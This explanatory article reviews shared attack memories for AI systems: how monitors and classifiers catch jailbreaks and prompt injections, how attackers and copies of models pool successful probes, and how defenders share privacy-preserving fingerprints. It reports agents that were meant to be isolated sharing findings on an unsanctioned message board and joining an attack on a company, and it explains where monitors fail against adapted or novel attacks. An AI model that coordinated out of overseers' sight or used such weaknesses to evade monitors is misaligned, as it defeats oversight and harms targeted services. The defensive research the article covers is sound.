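# Shared memory of attacks on AI systems: pooled defence against pooled probing

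## What is a shared attack memory, and who could have one?

A shared attack memory is a store of records about attacks on AI systems that more than one service, or more than one running copy of a model, can use. When a company notices that someone has talked its chatbot past its safeguards, it can record how and share the record so that the same method fails elsewhere. Attackers can also keep such a store, recording which attempts the defences stopped and which got through. Some of these attackers are AI systems, which people can run in large numbers and which can read one another's notes almost immediately.

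### Monitors, attacks and errors

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as help with making chemical weapons. People keep finding wordings that get round the training, so developers add a monitor, which is a classifier or another model that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and flags or blocks some of them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the two-stage monitor the company built for its Claude models. The first stage runs a lightweight check on every exchange, using signals from inside the model's own computation. If an exchange looks suspicious, a more powerful classifier in the second stage examines the user's message and the model's reply together and decides whether to block. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), in a month-long trial on real traffic, the first stage sent about 5.5% of traffic to the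 second, and the system refused 0.05% overall.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and gives a model an input that gets it to do what its safeguards should prevent. In a prompt injection, the user is more often the victim. Someone else hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to divert the model from the user's task. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls this indirect prompt injection because the attacker works through a resource that the model consumes. Usage varies; *BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025), for example, counts jailbreaks as a form of prompt injection.

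A monitor's false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of attacks that it misses. Suppose that a service handles a million harmless messages and a hundred attacks, and that its monitor has a false positive rate of 0.05% and a false negative rate of 5%. The monitor catches 95 attacks but also flags 500 harmless messages. Most of what it flags is harmless, even though the monitor is good, because attacks are rare. A memory built from flagged messages would therefore contain mostly harmless ones, unless they were filtered out.

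Developers can trade one error for the other by making the monitor stricter or laxer. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with extra protection against use in hacking. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately set the monitor to block many requests that were probably harmless, a band it calls a safety margin. A wider margin lets fewer attacks through but annoys more programmers.

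### The defender's cycle

A defender's memory fills up through five steps: detect, record, generalise, distribute, update.

The attacks most worth remembering are the ones the live monitor missed, so something else has to detect them. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers focus on reacting quickly to new jailbreaks instead of trying to build a defence that never fails. They assume that a slower review catches a harmful output after the user has already received it. Gill and colleagues at Microsoft name media reports, user complaints and analysis after a breach as the typical sources of detection, all of which take time. Once an attack is found, the service has a log entry containing the conversation and a note that it went wrong.

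The defender makes an attack record from the log entry. The record can be the attack's text, a fingerprint (a string of bits computed from the text, which other services can compare with their own fingerprints), or a description of the method. The text is the most exact of these but the hardest to share, because it comes from the conversation of a user who may have been harmless.

A record that matches only one exact text is of little use once the attacker changes a few words. Generalising means extending the record from a single attack to its attack family, the attacks that use the same method but differ in wording or target. Peng and colleagues had a language model write a thousand imitations of each attack strategy, aimed at a range of harmful requests. Their strongest defence trained the monitor on these imitations together with harmless messages. After this step, the memory holds a training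 set as well as the original record.

Sharing matters even inside one company. Gill and colleagues describe firms that run several AI services with separate logs, where privacy rules stop one service from showing its users' messages to another. They argue that an attack one service catches today may have gone unnoticed at another for months, though they offer this as motivation and do not measure it. In their design, the service that catches the attack broadcasts a fingerprint. The others then search their old logs for anything similar, flag new matches, and train their own monitors. Antivirus makers have exchanged fingerprints of malicious files in a similar way for decades. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, several large AI developers agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about jailbreaks and other weaknesses.

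In the last step, each deployment (an AI service with its own users, logs and monitor) changes its monitor and checks that the new version does not refuse too many harmless requests. Until then, a record in a database blocks no attacks. The defender keeps the new monitor and the results of the checks.

Fable 5 went through most of this cycle within weeks of its release. Researchers at Amazon reported a way past its safeguards, and by 30 June Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but produces more false positives during routine coding and debugging. The case is weak evidence of how long such repairs leave users exposed, because Anthropic had suspended the model for everyone on 12 June, after a US export-control order. The public could not use the technique while the company worked on the fix, whereas a model normally stays available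 during such work.

### The attacker's cycle

Attackers can build a shared memory in four steps: probe, record the result, share it, and reuse it. A probe is one attempt to learn what a defence lets through. After each probe, the attacker can record what they tried and how the defence responded. Records of failures are useful because they save others from repeating them, but records of the occasional success are more valuable.

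Attacks rarely succeed against a good monitor. In Anthropic's tests, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that succeed) fell from 86% for an unguarded model to 4.4% with the first version of its classifiers. Red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) made 198,000 attempts against the newer version over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. Attackers would find little if they had to repeat a search like that for every target, but they can skip it if they can read someone else's note of what worked.

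The attacker's cycle also has fewer steps, because attackers don't strip private data from notes before passing them on or test whether a method inconveniences harmless users. Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks takes account of how notes spread, since one of its four measures is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A technique that is already public gets the full score on that measure, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

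### Three kinds of attacker

How fast the notes travel, and whether a defender can see them, depends on who is sharing.

People have traded jailbreaks by hand for years. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) reconstructs which ones were popular on a given day, using data from Jailbreak Chat, a public website that listed jailbreaks and users' votes on them. In the reconstruction, one prompt after another goes "viral" and comes to dominate. This relies on a simplified model of users, in which novices tend to pick the prompt with the most votes and experienced users follow prompts whose votes are changing. This kind of memory is slow by machine standards because a person has to read and copy each entry. It is also public, so defenders can read it too.

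A second kind of attacker is a person who runs many copies of a model. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, reports that hackers are turning into "AI agent babysitters". Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree*, describes a criminal who used a swarm of AI agents against more than 100 companies. These cases show that one person can direct many copies at many targets, but they don't show how well the copies would do against an AI monitor, because the targets were companies. The defender has no access to any notes such copies keep.

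Copies can also misbehave without being told to. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another shared findings on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Because the company that runs such agents also runs the computers they communicate through, it has a chance to find and close the channel, which it would not have against an outside criminal.

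### Why copies need a channel

Copies of a model share weights, the numbers set by training, so they start with the same abilities and the same blind spots. But what one copy learns while it works stays with that copy unless it writes the information down where others can read it, or someone retrains the model.

*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) includes a small test of memory shared between sessions. The researchers built a code repository with two interchangeable login modules. The team had approved only one of them, and nothing in the code showed which. One session recorded the decision, and a fresh session then had to choose a module. The rate of repeated mistakes was 1.00 without the notes and 0.00 with them. A frontier model and a smaller one gave identical results, because neither could work out the team's decision without the notes.

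Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) isolated the channel more strictly in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*. In each run, they gave two of four agents one half each of an arithmetic problem. Every agent also had a scratch store that the instructions presented as its own, and nothing mentioned other agents. When the agents shared one store, both agents with half the problem reached the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher rebuilt the experiment independently. With private stores, they did so in 0 of 50 runs both times. Sharing a store was not enough by itself. After the researchers deleted the instruction "check your workspace again before submitting", agents running GPT-6 Astra read one another's entries in only one run, down from all 50. The researchers advise operators to treat any state that agents share as a communication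 channel, keep it separated, and log it. Although the tasks in the study were harmless, this advice also applies to shared attack memories.

A channel mainly saves time. In *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026), ten agents with a common memory worked through 50 questions each and did about as well as a single agent that had worked through 500. If probing behaves like question-answering, which the experiment did not test, ten copies would need as many probes in total as one copy, but a tenth of the time.

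### One attack, ten services

Suppose ten services run the same monitor, and so have the same gap, and an attacker has ten copies of a model, one for each service. On Monday one copy finds an attack that works and writes it in the notes the copies share, and all ten are using it that day. On Wednesday a reviewer at one service notices the attack, and that service blocks it immediately. On Thursday it shares an attack record with the other nine services. By Friday they have all updated their monitors, and the attack no longer works on any of the ten.

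The exposure window is the time from an attack's first use until every deployment it threatens blocks it. In this example it is four days. The idea is old in computer security. Schneier wrote about the "window of exposure" that a software flaw creates in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram* (2000), and later described it there as the area under a graph of danger against time (2001). The area is useful because the window's length alone doesn't show how many targets are open. For the ten services, a rough version of the area is the number of service-days, where one service-day is one service open to active attack for one day.

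The table shows variations of the example, based on two assumptions. When the defenders do not share, one more service detects the attack each day after Wednesday. When the attacker's copies do not share, one more copy finds the attack by itself each day after Monday.

| Who shares | Exposure window | Service-days |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's copies only | 11 days | 65 |
| Both sides, as in the example | 4 days | 38 |
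| Both sides, and all ten services update on Wednesday | 2 days | 20 |
| Defenders only | 4 days | 8 |

Sharing among the defenders shortens the window from eleven days to four. Doing Thursday's and Friday's work on Wednesday would shorten it to two. Faster sharing cannot shorten it further, because no defender has a record to share before Wednesday, although pooled logs might let somebody spot the attack sooner. The bottom row shows the same four-day window against an attacker whose copies cannot read one another's notes. In that case, the services spend about a fifth as long under attack.

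The attacker's copies go back to probing on Friday afternoon, so blocking one attack by then does not give the defenders a durable advantage. They have one only if the number of working attacks stays low even as attackers put in more effort. If the attacker finds one new attack a week, no attack works over the weekend. If shared notes raise the rate to one a day, about four attacks work at any given moment, even though the defenders block each one as quickly as before. To keep the number down, the defenders would have to shorten the window in which each attack works to match, or block whole attack families so that each new discovery takes more effort than the last. The question is whether pooling shortens that window faster than it speeds up discovery.

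## How does a monitor turn one detected attack into lasting protection?

For lasting protection, the defender has to use one attack record to block the whole attack family without also blocking harmless messages that resemble those attacks. Researchers have tested three ways of doing this. A monitor can compare each new message with stored attacks, so a new record takes effect as soon as someone adds it. A developer can generate many variants of the attack and retrain the monitor on them, which takes hours. Or the developer can retrain at regular intervals on recent traffic, using the monitor's own verdicts as labels, so nobody has to notice the individual attack.

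### Looking up similar past attacks

*Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (Leng, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) compares texts by the hidden states they produce in a language model. Comparing them word by word works badly, because two attacks that use the same method may have few words in common. A hidden state is the long list of numbers into which a layer of the model turns the text. Texts with related meanings tend to produce similar hidden states even when their wording differs. The paper's system, the Multi-Agent Adaptive Guard, keeps two banks of hidden states, one from known attacks and one from harmless messages.

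The system measures how alike two hidden states are by their cosine similarity. This treats each list of numbers as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions and takes the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

To check a message, the system picks the layer at which stored attacks and stored harmless messages are least alike on average. It takes the message's hidden state at that layer and retrieves the closest stored states from the attack bank and the harmless bank. It averages each set into a reference and gives the message the label of the closer one. For example, a message with a similarity of 0.82 to the attack reference and 0.79 to the harmless one counts as a jailbreak. The system assigns a label however small the difference is, even when the message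 resembles nothing in either bank.

New attacks can look harmless on this measure, so a second stage checks the label. One AI agent drafts a reply to the message, and another sends it back with comments until it judges the reply suitable. The system then saves the message's hidden state in a short-term store that lookups ignore. Only novel attacks and high-quality examples move into the long-term bank for use in future lookups. This lowers the risk that one wrong label leads to bad decisions later.

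Leng and colleagues tested the system with five open models and six types of attack, using 850 prompts of each type. They report 98% accuracy in their abstract, but the averages for the five models in their results table range from 74% to 94%. Performance varied most on requests translated into Zulu, where the system caught 92% of attacks with one model and 19% with two others.

On one of the models, the researchers also tested the two stages separately. Lookup alone caught 95% of the attacks from one automated method, but only 3% of those in Zulu and none of those disguised in a text encoding. Adding a memory of past attacks can also make a monitor worse at catching some attacks. The two agents alone caught 88% of the encoded attacks but only 60% with lookup added, probably because the lookup labelled encoded attacks harmless and the agents took that label into account. For another attack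 type, adding lookup raised the share caught from 57% to 76%.

*Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with a store of harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. When a message arrives, the system finds a few stored requests that resemble it and puts them, with their refusals, in front of the message, so that the model has examples of refusals to imitate. The store starts with 50,000 ordinary harmful requests. For each new attack, the researchers added 100 requests disguised in the same way.

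They tried this on three attacks that stood in for new ones, with three small open models. On average, the attack success rate fell from 13.3% to 0.0% for the first attack, from 53.4% to 20.4% for the second and from 58.3% to 9.7% for the third. A fixed set of refusal examples did worse on all three. For the second attack, nearly everything the system retrieved was of the right type once the store held 8 to 16 relevant entries, but the models still complied about a fifth of the time even with these examples. Average scores on standard tests of ability hardly changed, but the search model nearly doubled the memory needed, and answering took about two-thirds longer.

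### Storing how an attack works

*AgentAntibody* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies lookup to prompt injection against agents, which can send emails or make payments for a user. It stores a record of how each attack works. Each record has three main fields: the action the attacker wants, the means of persuasion (a claim of authority, for example), and how the action relates to the user's task. The record also lists conditions that should hold in an attack, exceptions that rule one out, and a response.

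To check a piece of text against a record, the system rates how well the text fits each of three fields, on a scale from 0 to 1. It averages the three ratings, multiplies the average by the share of the listed conditions that hold, and sets the score to zero if any exception applies. For example, ratings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, with three of four conditions met, give 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, which is a match if the record's threshold is 0.5. The system may then remove the hidden instruction, block one action or ask the user to confirm, while the rest of the task continues.

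The memory grows from the user's corrections. If the user reports an attack that matched no record, the system writes a new record, removes names, web addresses and other specific details, and checks that the record would have caught the attack. If the user reports a false alarm, the system narrows the record that caused it.

Weng and colleagues started with an empty memory and tested each attack before the system could learn from it. The cumulative attack success rate fell from 35.0% after five attacks to 6.1% after 80, when the memory held an average of only 2.44 records. On one benchmark, every attack succeeded against a version that stored the exact text of each attack, compared with 2.5% against the full system. On another benchmark, with longer and more varied tasks, the rates were 27.5% and 11.7%.

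The gap between 100% and 2.5% is partly due to how the researchers built the first benchmark. Each of its two agents has only two kinds of forbidden action, such as paying a new recipient, spread over 80 attacks. Two or three good records can cover those, but real attackers have more kinds to choose from. Exact text still did worse on all three benchmarks, which is a problem for any shared attack memory that passes on texts alone.

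### Generating variants and retraining on them

Peng and colleagues introduced the second method in November 2024 and called it jailbreak proliferation. They tested it on six attack strategies from earlier research, including encoded requests and conversations that escalate gradually. They gave the defence as little as one successful attack for each strategy. The language model summarised how the original attack worked before writing each of the thousand imitations.

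After training the monitor on these variants, the researchers adjusted its blocking threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged. Without that adjustment, a monitor could appear to improve just by blocking more of everything.

After an update using one example of each attack strategy, the success rate of new attacks in the same form fell by a factor of more than 240. The rate for altered forms, such as a request in a different code or with an extra layer of disguise, fell by a factor of more than 15. If half of all attempts had succeeded before the update, about 0.2% of attempts in the known form and about 3.3% of those in an altered form would succeed afterwards.

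Most of the benefit came from the number of variants. When the researchers trained the monitor only on the original examples, repeated to match the amount of data, 12% of attacks succeeded across the known and altered forms combined, compared with 1.3% when they used 1,000 variants per strategy. Which model wrote the variants mattered less. The success rate was about 40% lower with the strongest model than with the weakest, but it did not fall steadily as the models got stronger.

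Peng and colleagues compared retraining with four other ways of using the same variants. In one, a language model wrote text patterns for a filter to search for. The filter cut attacks in the known form more than 15-fold, but lost much more of its effect on altered forms than the retrained monitor did. Like the exact texts in Weng and colleagues' experiment, the patterns were too specific to how the original attack looked.

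Refusals of harmless messages rose only slightly after retraining. This result may make the method look slightly better than it is, because the harmless messages used for training and testing came from the same collection. The original monitor had probably never trained on that collection, so part of the improvement may come from exposure to it.

### Retraining on the monitor's own labels

Lookup and variants both start from an attack that somebody has recognised. *JailbreaksOverTime* tests whether a monitor can keep up with new attacks that nobody has identified for it, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless messages from February to December 2023.

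The researchers trained a monitor on one month of messages that people had labelled, then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, its false negative rate (the share of attacks it missed) rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The final rate is still low, but it is more than 25 times the initial one.

They then tried self-training. Each week, the current monitor labels each of that week's messages as an attack or harmless. The developer adds the labelled messages to the training set as if the labels were correct, trains a new monitor on everything collected so far, and uses it for the following week. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the share of missed attacks over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%. Weekly retraining with correct labels on every message did no better.

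A monitor can improve by training on its own verdicts when attacks change gradually. Suppose attackers make a small edit to a popular jailbreak every week. A monitor that has trained on the first version will probably recognise the second, which resembles it. Training on the second version then prepares the monitor for the third, which it might otherwise have missed.

A monitor that trains on its own labels needs good labels from the start and frequent updates. When the researchers began with one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-trained monitor caught 97.3% of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.3%, compared with 99.8% for one that continued to get correct labels. With updates every two months, it caught 95.5%, the same as a monitor with no updates. The researchers also tried to save computing power by retraining only on the half of the messages the monitor was least certain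 about. This worked slightly worse than no retraining, probably because the monitor most often mislabels the messages it is uncertain about.

Self-training fails on attacks unlike any earlier ones, because the monitor labels them harmless and the next round of training teaches the new monitor to do the same. The researchers tested this with two automated attack methods, which produce odd-looking strings or prompts absent from the dataset. Of the attacks that drew a harmful reply, the self-trained monitor caught 10% from one method and 14% from the other.

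Their remedy, active monitoring, looks at what a message does to a model:

1. A separate classifier checks whether the model's reply was harmful. If not, the process stops.
2. A language model splits the user's message into the harmful request and the text around it, which may be a jailbreak.
3. The system puts ten other harmful requests into that surrounding text, each asking for a different type of harm, and sends the results to a small test model.
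4. If the replies contain at least five types of harm, the system counts the surrounding text as a jailbreak.

The last two steps separate a reusable jailbreak from a message that happened to get one bad answer. Active monitoring caught 51% of the successful attacks from one automated method and 79% from the other. Its performance stayed constant over the ten months because a jailbreak, whatever it looks like, has to produce harmful replies.

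The drawback of active monitoring is its false positive rate of 1%, or 10,000 flags for every million harmless messages. The researchers therefore suggest using it to find suspicious messages for human analysts, who could add confirmed attacks to the training set. It also comes too late for the first victim, because it starts only after a harmful reply. But it can supply a first example from which a developer could generate variants.

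### When attackers adapt

In all these experiments, the researchers collected or generated the attacks in advance. A real attacker can see that an attack has stopped working and change it.

*JailbreaksOverTime* assumes that attackers either do not know about the monitor or do not try to evade it. The people who voted for jailbreaks in 2023 wanted prompts that worked on chatbots, and had no reason to care about a monitor that researchers would build later. The rise in missed attacks from 0.2% to 5.5% therefore shows how quickly a monitor becomes outdated when nobody is trying to defeat it, and it would probably become outdated faster if attackers were trying.

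The dataset also makes the task easier by reusing prompts. About 3,000 of its 3,900 jailbreaks come from 76 distinct prompts, each used many times with different harmful requests, so the monitor often received a prompt it had already trained on. This is realistic for novices who copy popular jailbreaks from a website, but less so for a skilled attacker who writes new ones.

The altered attacks in Peng and colleagues' test are closer to what an adaptive attacker would try, although the researchers chose the alterations without considering how the updated monitor behaved. In one example, 3.3% of altered attacks succeed after an update, compared with 0.2% of attacks in the known form. If attempts succeed independently of one another, an attacker needs about 30 attempts on average to succeed with altered attacks and about 500 with the known form. So the update makes the old attack hard to repeat,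 but modifying it remains fairly easy, especially for copies of a model that can divide the attempts among themselves and share the results.

Peng and colleagues point out that attackers who know how a developer generates variants might design attacks to exploit the process. They also warn that a fast response is of limited use when a single harmful answer can cause serious damage. It works better against misuse that takes many exchanges, because the developer can fix the weakness before the attacker finishes.

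### Response times in 2026

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Sangfor, is the most detailed account of updates to a live monitor. The system it describes has been the main way of updating the company's monitor since April 2026. The researchers chose retraining over looking up stored attacks because they think stored attacks generalise weakly to variants.

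To update the monitor, staff first confirm a new threat and collect at least 30 examples of it, which takes about two hours. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless, in about five hours. The system spends the next three hours checking these examples and selecting which to use. It keeps all those that the current monitor gets wrong or is unsure about, and only some of the rest. Training takes six hours. The whole update takes about 16 hours, or 24 if the monitor needs another round of training to correct remaining errors. The same work took 40 to 90 hours by hand.

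The harmless examples are as necessary as the attacks, because the developers could not have taught the monitor to tell harmful role-play from harmless role-play using attacks alone. Before its update on role-play, the monitor caught 97% of harmful requests framed as role-play, but it also blocked 67% of harmless ones. Afterwards it caught 98% of the harmful requests and blocked under 2% of the harmless ones.

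Ming and colleagues followed six of the new threats: three jailbreak methods and three kinds of harmful content that the monitor had not covered. The table gives the monitor's score on each threat at four points. The score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that were correct, and 100 is perfect.

| Threat, in order of update | Original monitor | Just before its own update | Just after | After all six updates |
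|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 73 | 73 | 97 | 96 |
| False claims about territory | 22 | 25 | 99 | 99 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61 | 70 | 99 | 99 |
| Help with gambling | 52 | 60 | 99 | 98 |
| Role-play | 84 | 87 | 98 | 98 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58 | 69 | 97 | 97 |

Each update fixed the threat it was made for, and later updates did not undo the fix, partly because the system always retrains from the same base model on examples kept from all earlier threats. Updates helped much less against threats they were not made for. After five such updates, the score for requests written in mathematical symbols had risen only from 58 to 69. Recording one attack can therefore protect against much of its family, but protecting against a new family largely requires a new record.

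The table also does not show how long the protection lasts against human attackers. The test messages for each threat stayed the same throughout, so the last column shows that the monitor still recognised the threat, but not whether attackers had found another version in the meantime.

From April to June, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. Staff had previously handled three or four a month. The exception was an attack in a language in which the models that generate the training examples write poorly. Those models also generate the harmless examples, so an automatic update cannot easily fix the weakness in such languages.

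Sangfor's 16 hours start only when staff have confirmed the threat, and they do not include the review before release. Suppose a service needs two days to notice an attack, as in the example of the ten services. Its exposure window would be 88 to 138 hours with updates by hand, and 64 to 72 hours with the automatic system. The window would be only a quarter to a half shorter, even though the update is several times faster. Any further improvement has to come mostly from earlier detection.

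Sangfor searches its traffic for groups of at least 30 messages whose meaning is far from anything in the training data. Staff then decide whether each group represents a new threat. Sangfor leaves this decision to people partly to stop attackers from feeding false examples into the training set. In Ming and colleagues' comparison, another system updated itself only when messages looked unusual, so it never reacted to the two kinds of misinformation, which read like ordinary text.

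Anthropic has said more about its monitors' errors than about how quickly it updates them. It wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, and promised to reduce false positives as quickly as it could. Poireault reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026) that when the company released its new classifier in July, it also opened a programme for security researchers to submit jailbreaks. Such a programme could help Anthropic detect attacks sooner. Poireault does not say how long the new classifier took to build and test.

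*Constitutional Classifiers++* adds two lessons from Anthropic's updates. First, developers who test new versions only on artificial attacks risk building a monitor that does well on those attacks and little else, so people have to keep attacking it too. Second, some effective jailbreaks came from bugs in the software around the classifiers. Even a perfect classifier gives no protection if a bug keeps it from working, so the record of such an attack should lead to a software repair.

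Updates can also make a monitor more permissive. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It continued to block work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology. Such a change can let past attacks through again unless the developer tests the new version against them. Sangfor requires this test before release and trains the new monitor further if its score on any earlier threat falls by more than five points.

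## How can attack records be shared without exposing users' messages?

Lookup, variants and retraining all require messages that a developer can read. Another service often has no right to read those messages, even when the same company runs both services. Gill and colleagues give the example of a cloud provider with two corporate customers. The same attacker may target both customers, but contracts and privacy laws such as Europe's GDPR prevent the provider from comparing their logs.

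These rules protect harmless users as well as attackers. Most of what a monitor flags is harmless, so a service that sent every flagged message to its peers would mostly share the private messages of people who had done nothing wrong.

### Hashes and embeddings

A company could share a hash instead, which is a short string computed from a text. Identical texts have identical hashes, but changing a single letter produces an entirely different one. Hashes work well for antivirus software, because malicious files often spread as identical copies, but poorly for jailbreaks, which anyone can reword. SimHash, a method for finding near-duplicate web pages, gives similar hashes to texts with many words in common. It tolerates small edits but has trouble with a full paraphrase, which may share few words with the original.

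Embeddings are better for matching paraphrases. Like the hidden states in Leng and colleagues' system, an embedding is a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. But an attacker who obtains an embedding can often recover the text. In the usual method, one model guesses the text, the attacker computes the embedding of the guess, and another model revises the guess to bring its embedding closer to the original. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) used up to five revisions to recover instructions from the embeddings of a commercial OpenAI model. They recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones exactly, ignoring capitals and stray spaces. All the instructions were only 60 to 80 characters long, and stock phrases may have made the health-related ones easier to guess.

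Longer texts are harder to recover word for word. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports recovering 94% of passages of 32 tokens (words or parts of words) but only 8% of passages of about 81 tokens, although the two tests also used different embedding models. But an attacker may not need every word. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes a method that recovered sensitive information from embeddings of emails from the energy company Enron, with a leakage rate above 80% for every embedding model tested.

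### How BinaryShield makes a fingerprint

BinaryShield, which Gill and colleagues published in September 2025, discards most of the detail in an embedding and adds noise to the rest. The service that detects an attack does the following before anything leaves its own systems:

1. It replaces names, account numbers and other personal data with placeholders such as [PERSON].
2. It computes an embedding of the remaining text.
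3. It keeps only the sign of each number in the embedding, writing 1 for a positive number and 0 otherwise.
4. It flips some of these bits at random.
5. It broadcasts the resulting string of bits to the other services.

The other services make fingerprints of their own messages in the same way, including the random flips. To compare two fingerprints, they count the positions where the bits differ (the Hamming distance). For example, 10110 and 10011 differ in two positions, so their distance is 2. If the distance is below a chosen threshold, the messages count as a match. Each service reports only how many matches it found.

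The random flipping is a form of randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed for surveys in 1965. Asked an embarrassing yes-or-no question, a respondent answers truthfully with a known probability and otherwise gives the opposite answer. No single answer proves anything about the person who gave it, but the researcher can still estimate how many people would truthfully say yes. BinaryShield treats each bit as such an answer and keeps it with probability

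p = e^α / (e^α + 1)

where e is about 2.718 and the company chooses α. At α = 0 the probability is one half, so the fingerprint is pure noise. At α = 2 the service keeps each bit with a probability of 88%. A smaller α gives more privacy.

### An example with 1,000 bits

Suppose two related prompts have 1,000-bit fingerprints that differ in 100 bits before any flipping. Both services keep each bit with 90% probability, which corresponds to an α of about 2.2.

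Flipping changes whether two bits agree only if exactly one of them flips, which has a probability of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Of the 900 positions where the fingerprints agreed, an average of 900 × 0.18 = 162 now differ. Of the 100 where they differed, an average of 100 × 0.82 = 82 still do. The average distance is therefore 162 + 82 = 244.

Unrelated prompts differ in about half of their bits, or 500, and flipping leaves that average unchanged. The gap between related and unrelated prompts has shrunk from 400 bits to 256. It shrinks further as the services add noise:

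| Chance of keeping each bit | α | Related prompts | Unrelated prompts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | no limit | 100 | 500 | 400 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 244 | 500 | 256 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 400 | 500 | 100 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 484 | 500 | 16 |

These are averages, and the distance between two unrelated fingerprints typically varies by about 16 bits either way. In the last row, the gap is no larger than that variation, so in a log of 100,000 unrelated messages, about 16,000 would look at least as close to the attack as a typical related prompt.

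The privacy guarantee is weaker than it may appear, because α applies to each bit separately. If each bit has a 90% chance of being kept, a 1 in the shared fingerprint is nine times as likely if the original bit was 1 as if it was 0. One bit gives only modest evidence, but the evidence from a thousand bits adds up. Anyone who suspects that a user sent a particular message can compute its fingerprint without noise and compare it with the shared one. The right guess would differ in about 100 bits, and an unrelated guess in about 500. More noise would make such checks harder, but it would also make attacks harder to match.

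### Results

Gill and colleagues tested whether the system could recognise attacks after GPT-4o had reworded them. They measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of declared matches that are real) and recall (the share of real matches that the system finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect F1 score is 1, and low precision or low recall pulls it down. On full paraphrases, SimHash had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.80, for an F1 of 0.77. BinaryShield scored 0.94 with 768-bit fingerprints and an α of 2. BinaryShield's advantage appears only with heavy rewording. Both methods were nearly perfect when GPT-4o replaced up to ten words with synonyms. With twenty replacements, BinaryShield scored 0.99 and SimHash scored 0.96.

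Half of the pairs in this test were real matches, a far higher share than a service would find in its logs. BinaryShield's precision of 0.92 and recall of 0.95 imply that it wrongly matched about 8% of the unrelated pairs. At that rate, a service searching 100,000 harmless messages would get about 8,000 false matches for each fingerprint it received. The service would need a stricter threshold, which would miss more real attacks.

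In a second, more realistic test, the researchers hid paraphrased attacks among real chatbot conversations in a simulated company log of 100,000 entries, then searched for each attack's counterpart. BinaryShield ranked the right entry first in 79.2% of searches and in the top five in 92.9%. Ordinary embeddings, which have no privacy protection, did so in 85.3% and 96.5%. An analyst who can read five candidates would therefore lose little by using fingerprints. But every attack in this test had a counterpart in the log. A service that has never received the attack would still get the five closest messages, and the test does not show how well it could tell that none of them is a match.

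BinaryShield's search took 0.38 seconds for 968 attacks, compared with 14.5 seconds using ordinary embeddings, because computers can compare bits much faster than long lists of decimal numbers.

Lowering α strengthened privacy but quickly made the system less useful. With a log of 50,000 entries, it ranked the right entry first in 73% of searches at α = 1.5, 44% at α = 1 and 14% at α = 0.75. At α = 0.1, where the service flips nearly half the bits, it never ranked the right entry first. Gill and colleagues suggest an α of 2 to 2.5 for sharing inside one organisation, which already has other safeguards. Sharing between companies might require more noise, which would mean missing more attacks.

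### What the tests left out

Gill and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could reconstruct messages from the fingerprints. Research on milder protections suggests that this depends on whether the attacker prepares for the protection. Seputis and colleagues rounded each number in an embedding to one of at most 256 values, which is much less coarse than keeping only its sign. Without rounding, the overlap between reconstructed and original texts ranged from 36 to 63 points across five datasets, on a scale where 100 means identical. Rounding cut the range to 16 to 27 points and hardly affected search quality. However, the reconstruction model had been trained on unrounded embeddings, so it was not prepared for rounded ones.

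Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, studied an attacker who prepares for noise. They added random noise to the embeddings of short texts. For a reconstruction model trained without noise, this cut the overlap between the reconstructed and original texts from 63 points to 13. When they trained one model to remove the noise and another to reconstruct the text from the cleaned embeddings, the overlap rose to 49 points, or 78% of the level without noise.

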